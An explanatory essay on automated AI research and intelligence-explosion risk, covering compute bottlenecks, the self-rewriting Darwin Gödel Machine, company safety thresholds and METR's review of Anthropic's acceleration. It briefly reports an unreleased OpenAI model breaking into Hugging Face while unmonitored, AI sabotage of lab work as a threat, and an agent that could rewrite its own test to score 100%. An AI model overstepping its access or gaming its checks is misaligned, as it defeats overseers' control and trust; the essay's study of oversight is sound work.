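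This is the same return to research that Cunningham and colleagues put at about one. Full automation makes the rest of their condition easier to meet, because more efficient software directly provides more researchers. But the return can still be too low for acceleration.

The evidence on the return to research effort is weak. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill review estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, with ranges that run from below one to above it. Researchers often measure effort by counting papers or a company's staff, but both measures miss ideas that come from elsewhere. When Ho and Whitfill account for the contribution of growing compute to past progress, the returns fall below one.

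The most serious objection to a software-only explosion is that limited compute could prevent it. AI researchers have to run experiments, and in Eth and Davidson's scenario the number of chips stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute went into final training runs and the rest went into experiments. If 200,000 AI researchers have to share the chips that 100,000 used before, each can run half as many experiments.

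Economists often describe such cases with a formula for two inputs:

progress = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is research labour and E is compute for experiments, both set to 1 today, and ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is above zero, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below zero, progress has a ceiling however much labour is added. At ρ = −1, the ceiling is 2, and the formula gives the same answer as Amdahl's law when half of the work speeds up.

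Davidson discussed this objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. If ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times as fast. By the same formula, a thousand times as much research labour would make it about 10 times as fast.

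Critics are right that a ceiling like this would stop an explosion from continuing indefinitely. It would still allow an extraordinary change, since at 30 times today's speed, a year's progress would take 12 days. Unless ρ is much further below zero, the argument about compute is therefore mainly about how far an acceleration could go.

Nobody knows the value of ρ for AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) analysed data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 in two ways. Labour seemed able to substitute for compute when they simply counted research compute, but the two seemed to be complements when they accounted for the growing size of frontier models.

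The two results differ because the same chips can run fewer full-size experiments as models get bigger. Which analysis is more relevant depends on how often a result from a small model holds for a large one. If it usually does, a clever researcher can learn a lot with little compute. Otherwise, good judgment can make some large experiments unnecessary, but not all of them.

Ho and Whitfill argue that new experiments would now do more to settle the question than further analysis of old data. A company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone would barely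 speed up their progress, compute would be the bottleneck.

Compute also doesn't stay fixed outside the thought experiment. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their full model and show that it could in principle sustain an acceleration even without better algorithms. It would be slower than a software loop because chips and power stations take time to build.

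### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025, researchers working with the Japanese company Sakana AI released the Darwin Gödel Machine, a small working example of a program that rewrites itself. Unlike Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, it makes a change without first proving that the change is useful, and then tests the result.

*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) examined the published results of a system that starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a change to its software and writes the new code. The resulting agent then attempts the same kind of tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive, and later rounds can build on any agent there.

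After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had rewritten their own software to view only the relevant lines of a file, replace exact pieces of text, and produce several solutions before picking one.

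The improvements carried over from one benchmark to the other. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that developed on Polyglot. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with the Polyglot agent scoring only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

There is also evidence of real feedback, in which better coding agents design better changes. In one comparison, a fixed agent designed all the changes, which removed this feedback, and the best score on SWE-bench was 39%. Self-improvement therefore seems to account for about 11 of the 30 points gained without this restriction. The other 19 needed only repeated attempts by the same designer.

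The system is still far from an open-ended loop. Its language model never changed, so the agents were finding better ways to use a fixed set of abilities, and each new editing tool would probably help less than the last. The tests and the procedure for choosing which agent to modify also stayed fixed. Almost half of the agents it generated on SWE-bench could no longer edit code properly.

The scores also can't show whether the reproduction number was above one. For it to be above one, later agents would have to make larger improvements than earlier ones with the same effort, but the rise from 20% to 50% could have come from gains that grew, shrank or stayed the same.

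A fixed test is also a safeguard, because an agent that could rewrite its own test could reach 100% by making the questions easier. But as long as people write the test, they decide what counts as an improvement, and the agent can only get better at what they thought to measure.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from industry and nonprofits.

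Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement. But 16 of the interviews included doubts about explosive growth, usually for technical reasons. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Many of the researchers therefore accepted that a loop was possible but doubted that it would be strong enough to produce explosive growth.

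Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Another, from a frontier company, said that self-improvement requires a minimum level of ability, and that the key is whether a model can judge its own answers. Once it can, this participant argued, human time is no longer a major constraint.

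People at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen first-hand how earlier objections failed. Some sceptics pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Both explanations could be true, and people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take jobs at those companies.

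The sample can't show how common these views are among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions for some of the main comparisons.

The interviews are also more than a year old, a long time in this field. One participant wanted to see when AI would manage tasks that take a person 40 hours, and guessed this might need five more doublings. METR's November 2026 figure of up to 27 hours is less than one doubling short of 40.

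Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion for participants as exponential growth in capability that, past a certain point, continues without human intervention. Participants who expected rapid compounding progress at companies still staffed by people had no separate way to say so. The researchers also defined automated research systems as systems that contribute meaningfully to frontier models, which today's coding agents already do.

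Participants disagreed about whether governments or companies should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response. One forecaster thought that a precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, would be easy to check, but that the more precise the limit, the less closely it would track the explosion people are worried about. Several participants preferred requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research, so that outsiders could respond as the evidence changed.

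## Where have AI companies drawn the line?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each described a level of AI-driven research at which they would need stronger safeguards. These thresholds appear in their safety frameworks, documents that explain which severe dangers a company tests for and how it will respond. The companies set the thresholds themselves and can change them, as all three have since the start of 2025.

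### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI R&D crossed if either of these is true:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of the automation of AI R&D.

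The first test concerns what the models could do, so Anthropic could cross the threshold without dismissing anyone. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, an AI system that did the same work for $4 million would count, but one that cost $40 million would not. Allowing the AI to cost more than the researcher is sensible because the price of a given level of AI ability usually falls quickly.

The second test requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at least twice as fast as they otherwise would, and twice as fast as they ever did over three or more model generations before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that much of the speedup comes from automation and not from extra staff or chips, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

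The first test is whether AI could sustain research without researchers, and the second is how much AI speeds research up. A company could pass the second with all its researchers still working. Neither test depends on how much of the work AI does, so Claude's share of Anthropic's code or R&D cannot show whether the company has crossed the threshold.

In principle, the threshold also covers automated research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons. Anthropic tests only AI R&D for now, because AI systems are probably strongest there and their ability is easier to assess. It also says that faster AI progress could quickly lead to all the other dangers its policy covers.

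### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive without people, but none for AI research. Anthropic added one in October 2024, out of concern that AI might advance faster than the company could evaluate it. In March 2025 the company split the AI research threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research work at the company, and the higher level if it dramatically accelerated the growth of effective compute.

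The lower level soon became hard to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling it out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". The answer mattered less by then because Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold.

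Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold, apparently just as it was about to cross it. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a separate threshold for the main danger behind the old one, which was that AI systems might sabotage Anthropic's work from the inside. The sabotage threshold depends on what AI systems can access and how heavily people rely on them, as well as on their abilities. This makes it a better guide to the danger, because an agent that couldn't do a junior researcher's whole job might still be able to edit the code that trains the next model.

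For automated research, version 3.0 kept only the higher level. A model would cross it if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic said it meant the rate of progress.

The difference matters because researcher uplift can be much larger than the gain in the rate of progress. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold uplift from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the same month, so Anthropic might have crossed a productivity threshold while it was clarifying the wording.

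Version 3.1 also introduced the two current tests, but at the time Anthropic compared progress only with the rate it would expect without AI's help. Suppose AI capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year. The remaining problems are harder, so people working without AI would now manage only 5 points a year, but with AI's help they still manage 10. That is fast enough under version 3.1, because it is twice the rate expected without AI. Under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 20 points a year, which is twice the earlier rate.

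Anthropic made this change because AI's help might keep offsetting the growing difficulty, leaving progress steady. The company says the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The change makes sense if the danger is acceleration. Under it, a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress, which is roughly Bostrom's crossover, without crossing the threshold. The change also made the threshold harder to meet at a time when Anthropic's models were improving quickly. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration, whereas now this has to seem likely. Anthropic lists its changes publicly, so outsiders can at least see that the threshold has moved.

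### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lists AI self-improvement as one of three main categories of danger, along with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI is concerned that self-improvement could make AI systems harder for people to control. The framework has two levels in each category.

OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold is based on researcher uplift, but OpenAI does not give a number for it. The uplift from an assistant depends on the researcher, since someone with a backlog of experiments to build gains far more than someone who is stuck for ideas.

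OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI R&D. A model qualifies if it is an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, shortened to four weeks.

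The second sign, faster progress, does not match OpenAI's definition of the Critical level very well. That definition is based on autonomy, and progress can accelerate while people still direct it.

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a report on their abilities and safety tests. OpenAI rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High. Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has released outside the company. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for admitting this but doubts that its safeguards would be enough "if it mattered most".

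These levels may change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The November ratings still used the High and Critical levels.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised twice in 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. Two of them concern machine learning research. The acceleration level applies once AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. The automation level applies once AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost.

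Google's automation level resembles Anthropic's first test but allows much less extra cost. A system that could replace researchers at four times their cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's. Google also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to give its staff time to prepare. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it judged that the model had reached neither of the two research levels.

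Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for AI research.

### The thresholds compared

In this table, "before" means that the sign can appear before research speeds up, and "after" means that the speed-up has to happen first.

| Threshold | What it measures | Number | Baseline | Before or after? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
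| Anthropic, first test | Substitution for all researchers and research engineers | Up to 5 times the cost | Its own staff | Before | Outside review if the public risk report leaves out important information; a delay in some competitive situations |
| Anthropic, second test | Rate of progress | 2 times | The rate expected without AI, and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Either, since an expected doubling counts | Same as the first test |
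| OpenAI, High | Researcher uplift | None | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Before or during | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical, first sign | Ability of a research agent | None ("superhuman") | Human research scientists | Before | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical, second sign | Rate of progress | 5 times, for several months | Progress in 2024 | After | Same as the first sign |
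| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Rate of progress | About 2 times | Progress in 2020–2024 | After | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Substitution for any research team | About the same cost | Google's own teams | Before | Same, with a higher level of security |

The same development could cross one company's threshold and fall well short of another's. If AI tripled the rate of progress while people still ran the research, it would reach Google's acceleration level and probably cross Anthropic's threshold, but it would not reach OpenAI's Critical level.

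None of these thresholds is a definition of AGI, which OpenAI defines separately in its charter.

### What a company has to do after crossing

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The 2026 policy no longer makes this promise unconditionally. Anthropic argues that if one company stops while less careful ones continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments in such a situation, although readers could easily think it had bound itself.

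Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations after one of its models crosses the threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses it. Anthropic would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic would then wait until its own measures were at least as good.

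Neither situation is very likely. Several companies now release models of similar ability within weeks of each other, and a single careless competitor would rule out the second. In a close race, Anthropic would therefore not be obliged to delay, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Some consequences don't depend on competitors. If Anthropic crosses the threshold and leaves important information out of its public risk report, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Anthropic also plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. By April 2026, it had begun ambitious security research projects. Starting early is sensible because defences against the best-resourced hackers could take longer to build than the next model.

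Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. Under them, a developer should be able to argue that neither its own employees, including the chief executive, nor even hackers backed by a powerful state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers do not.

OpenAI's consequences look tougher. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be, and until it does, the framework calls for a halt. However, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. To lower its safeguards for this reason, OpenAI would have to say so publicly, remain more protective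 than the rival and conclude that the overall risk would not rise much.

OpenAI has already had to respond to a possible Critical rating in another category, cybersecurity. In summer 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyberattack abilities in Astra, which was still in development. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and made a new monitoring system mandatory for its most capable models. The system checks every fragment of text a model produces and adds about 20% to the computing cost. By November, OpenAI had released two models with a Critical cyber rating. It might respond to a Critical rating for self-improvement in the same way, with a delay and expensive new safeguards.

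All such thresholds depend on the company noticing that a model has reached them, and an incident that summer exposed this weakness. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what it could do.

### Objections to OpenAI's fivefold test

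*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 forum post, argues that the test for Critical self-improvement comes too late, is too vague to measure and leaves the decision to OpenAI.

The objection about timing is strong. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would see as much progress as in two and a half years at the 2024 pace before the test was met, and the post's estimate of the total is about three years. At one generation every four weeks, six months allows six new generations of models, each of which could help build the next. Even three months would allow three generations.

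According to the post, OpenAI's other sign, the superhuman research scientist, would also come too late, even if it appeared first, because by then the model could already do AI research better than the best people. OpenAI also doesn't describe a test for it, so staff who disagreed about whether an agent was superhuman would have no agreed way to decide.

"Generational improvement" has the same problem. OpenAI gives one example but no way to measure whether another step is equally large. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same autumn as GPT-6 Astra, and the framework does not make clear whether GPT-6.2 was a new generation, half a generation or a minor update. A company could therefore avoid the threshold by calling its improvements small.

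The post also argues that measurement uncertainty might hide even a fivefold acceleration. It cites Epoch AI's estimate of how long pretraining algorithms take to double in efficiency, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, so a fivefold change should still be detectable on this measure, but a twofold change might not be. The objection is therefore more damaging to Anthropic's test than to OpenAI's. The post prefers Anthropic's lower number because it would give an earlier warning, but an earlier warning is harder to distinguish from noise. Much of the recent progress has also come from later phases of training, for which the estimates are even less precise.

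The third objection is that OpenAI judges itself. When it released GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026, outside organisations tested the model's biological and cyber abilities, but none assessed self-improvement. OpenAI would lose a lot of money by halting development, so its own finding that it doesn't need to halt is weak evidence.

The post proposes the simpler rule of halting when METR's time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body making the decision. Two months is about 340 working hours, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. METR's highest figure in November 2026 was 27 hours. If that figure doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 340 hours in about 13 months, around the end of 2027.

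This rule is much clearer than a generational improvement, but it is less precise than it looks. METR's method allows the horizons to be off by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by more than four months in either direction. METR would also have to find people willing to spend two months on each test task. Because a long time horizon is weak evidence of research taste, the rule might halt development long before AI could sustain it. The proposed number would work better as a trigger for an outside review, since a false alarm would then be much less disruptive than one that stops a whole company.

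### Why the companies leave room for judgment

Anthropic used to name specific tests in advance. In 2024 it began requiring an argument that a model was still far enough from each threshold instead. It said that fixed tests can miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Anthropic's own experience supports this. Its 2023 policy automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without people. A year later, Anthropic decided that the level of this ability it had originally chosen did not justify those safeguards. One of its early measures of autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The best models now manage tasks more than three times as long, so if Anthropic had promised to stop there, it would have had to stop or break its promise long ago.

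In its statement on Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI also wrote that it had created its framework as a guide for identifying progress and then planning what the company would do.

Anthropic acknowledges that this flexibility may leave companies with very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether each risk assessment is adequate. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems are just as risky, it also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board's members.

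The argument for using judgment instead of fixed tests does not show that the company should be the judge. An independent panel could weigh changing evidence just as flexibly if it had the same access as the company. Anthropic's outside reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements with it, but they cannot overrule it.

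## Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In November 2026, this question had three answers. Anthropic wrote that it might be about to cross its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public.

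### From February to November

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research in any field. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small and its questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

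METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. By the summer, this was the more pressing possibility. In April, Anthropic had written that the speed-up from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling. In its second risk report, on August 14, it said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that it did so less confidently because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests.

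A private version of the August report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

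No measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but so was the opposite one, and the choice determined whether the public heard that the company was at its threshold or below it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

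METR published its review on November 5, along with a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated that same week in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR calls this an early warning threshold, but almost four months passed between July 15 and the first outside opinion that Anthropic might have crossed it. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic would have made more than seven months of progress at the old pace in that time.

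### What METR saw and what it could publish

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29 and put in roughly the work of 2.5 full-time staff. Its members interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it needed mostly to analyse the data.

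Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected, including test scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself. The scores matter because a model can help with research inside a company long before it is released, or even if it never is. METR could place such a model on the timeline using the date most Anthropic staff first had access to it.

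Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR was allowed to disclose whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

As a result, METR, quoted by Brinsa, says readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable worry if the details concern training methods. It also makes the case for secrecy strongest for the evidence that best shows what is speeding up AI research.

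McCandlish, who helps decide whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

### The index behind the estimate

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

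The published part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Anthropic includes some of its own tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. In METR's main analysis, scores rose by roughly 15 points a year before October 2025 and roughly 29 points a year afterward, about 1.9 times as fast.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, it got values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

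This assumption matters so much because a test gives only the percentage of tasks that a model completes. Suppose a model's score goes from 50% to 80%. A small gain in ability could produce that rise if the tasks are all about equally hard, but the model must have improved a lot if they range from very easy to very hard. The same results can therefore be consistent with steady progress or a sharp acceleration, depending on how hard the later tasks were.

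When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 (also reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica, 2026). METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a worse guide to real progress than Anthropic's. Only the first explanation would lower the estimate for Anthropic.

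METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. It had little evidence about messier work. Reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of task, so an index built from such tasks could rise faster than general usefulness.

### One jump or a steeper climb?

Much of the extra progress came with a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. In the two months since Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best score had risen by about 8 points, as much as it had previously gained in six months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, shows how much the estimated acceleration depended on where Anthropic split its data. The pace had risen by a factor of 1.86 if the faster period started with Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it started with Opus 4.6, a few months later. The later start leaves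 such a short period that one good model accounts for nearly the whole trend.

Over the past year, a one-time jump in progress can look like a lasting increase in its pace, but only a lasting increase would keep adding to the gains. Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress, and a single jump gives little reason to expect a faster pace to last.

METR's data from unreleased models helped distinguish a one-time jump from a faster pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the pace otherwise unchanged, could still explain the data from public models alone. The newer internal models rule out that explanation because their scores kept climbing quickly after the jump.

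They do not rule out a mixture of a jump and a faster pace. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted the data well. With so few models, no statistical method can decide between this and METR's 1.9. The mixture would mean that the acceleration was real and important but had not yet reached a factor of two.

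### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had increased its training compute faster than before. It judged that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and its main reasons are redacted.

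The interviews show why nobody can give a precise share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. The two researchers could also both be right about the same result. A discovery would depend on both hiring and AI if a new employee had a good idea that nobody would have spent two days coding, and an agent tested it in an hour.

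AI progress has also sped up before for reasons that had little to do with automated research. Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several trends to measures of AI ability, including a straight line, a line with one bend, and curves that steepen gradually. The acceleration it found seems to have come largely from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these in 2024, when AI wrote little of the companies' code. Someone who looked only at the scores might still have credited AI agents for the acceleration.

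A discovery like that can raise the pace for a year or more, because companies need time to exploit it. If somebody at Anthropic made a similar discovery in late 2025, the graph would look much the same as if automation had caused the improvement. METR saw internal records that could distinguish the two, but outsiders can't see those records and can't tell from the graph alone why the models improved.

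### Does the evidence meet the test?

The dispute is about the second of Anthropic's two tests, which concerns the rate of progress. Nobody in it argues that Anthropic has met the first test, AI that could replace all its researchers. METR understood that AI could not yet make very significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life".

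Cotra argues that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and the increase to be plausibly due to AI. She cites METR's finding that progress was about twice as fast and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

The match is inexact because METR compared the recent pace with an average over March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy's baseline is the *fastest* pace that Anthropic had sustained. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which lowers the average. If its best sustained pace was 20% above the average, progress would now have to be 2.4 times the average to cross the threshold.

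The policy also requires progress to be at least twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and METR's central figures fall short of that. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI has made progress only about 1.7 times as fast. With the same 80% share, the pace would have to reach almost 2.7 before AI had doubled it. AI would have more than doubled the pace if research had become so much harder that progress without AI would have slowed down. But then AI would account for more than the whole increase, and METR's guess of 80% would be too low.

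The public evidence therefore fits Anthropic's "may imminently meet" better than Cotra's "already". The redacted evidence might well change this conclusion, since METR's judgment is based on more than the index.

The policy's wording counts in Cotra's favour, because Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes *or expects* a doubling. If the company expected to meet the test within a few months, it would arguably have met it already. The word "may" avoids this conclusion, because a company can think something possible without expecting it. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Anthropic would need some reason to expect its progress to stop just short of a doubling.

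### What a doubling would require of researchers

Cotra also argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. The arithmetic starts with effective compute. Suppose training compute normally triples every year and better algorithms normally make it three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows

3 × 3 = 9 times a year.

Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so compute still supplies only a factor of 3. Algorithms have to supply the rest:

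81 / 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3

Algorithmic progress must therefore be three times as fast as normal, because compute, which supplies half of the usual growth, has not sped up.

Researchers also need compute for experiments, and a Cobb-Douglas function is a simple way to combine the two. With equal weights for labour, L, and compute for experiments, E, it is

pace of algorithmic progress = L^½ × E^½

where all three are 1 at the start. More labour always helps, but it helps less and less if compute stays the same. Four times the labour doubles the pace, and nine times the labour triples it. So if AI has tripled the pace of algorithmic progress without any extra compute for experiments, it has multiplied labour by nine.

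Nine times the labour means that everyone thinks, codes, reads and talks nine times as fast. Nine times the staff would not be equivalent, because they would get in each other's way and repeat each other's work. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring any number of people.

She gives a range of 4 to 9 for the initial doubling because both the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. She raises the figure to about 10 for today because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more every month to maintain the new pace.

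The result depends heavily on the measured speed-up. If s is the overall pace compared with the old one, the same reasoning gives

L = (2s − 1)²

At METR's speed-up of 1.9, the uplift is about 8. It is only 2.6 at a speed-up of 1.3, and 25 at a speed-up of 3, and METR would not be surprised by either speed-up. An uplift of 2.6 would mean that a company's staff have very good tools, while an uplift of 25 would let a researcher do two weeks of work in a morning.

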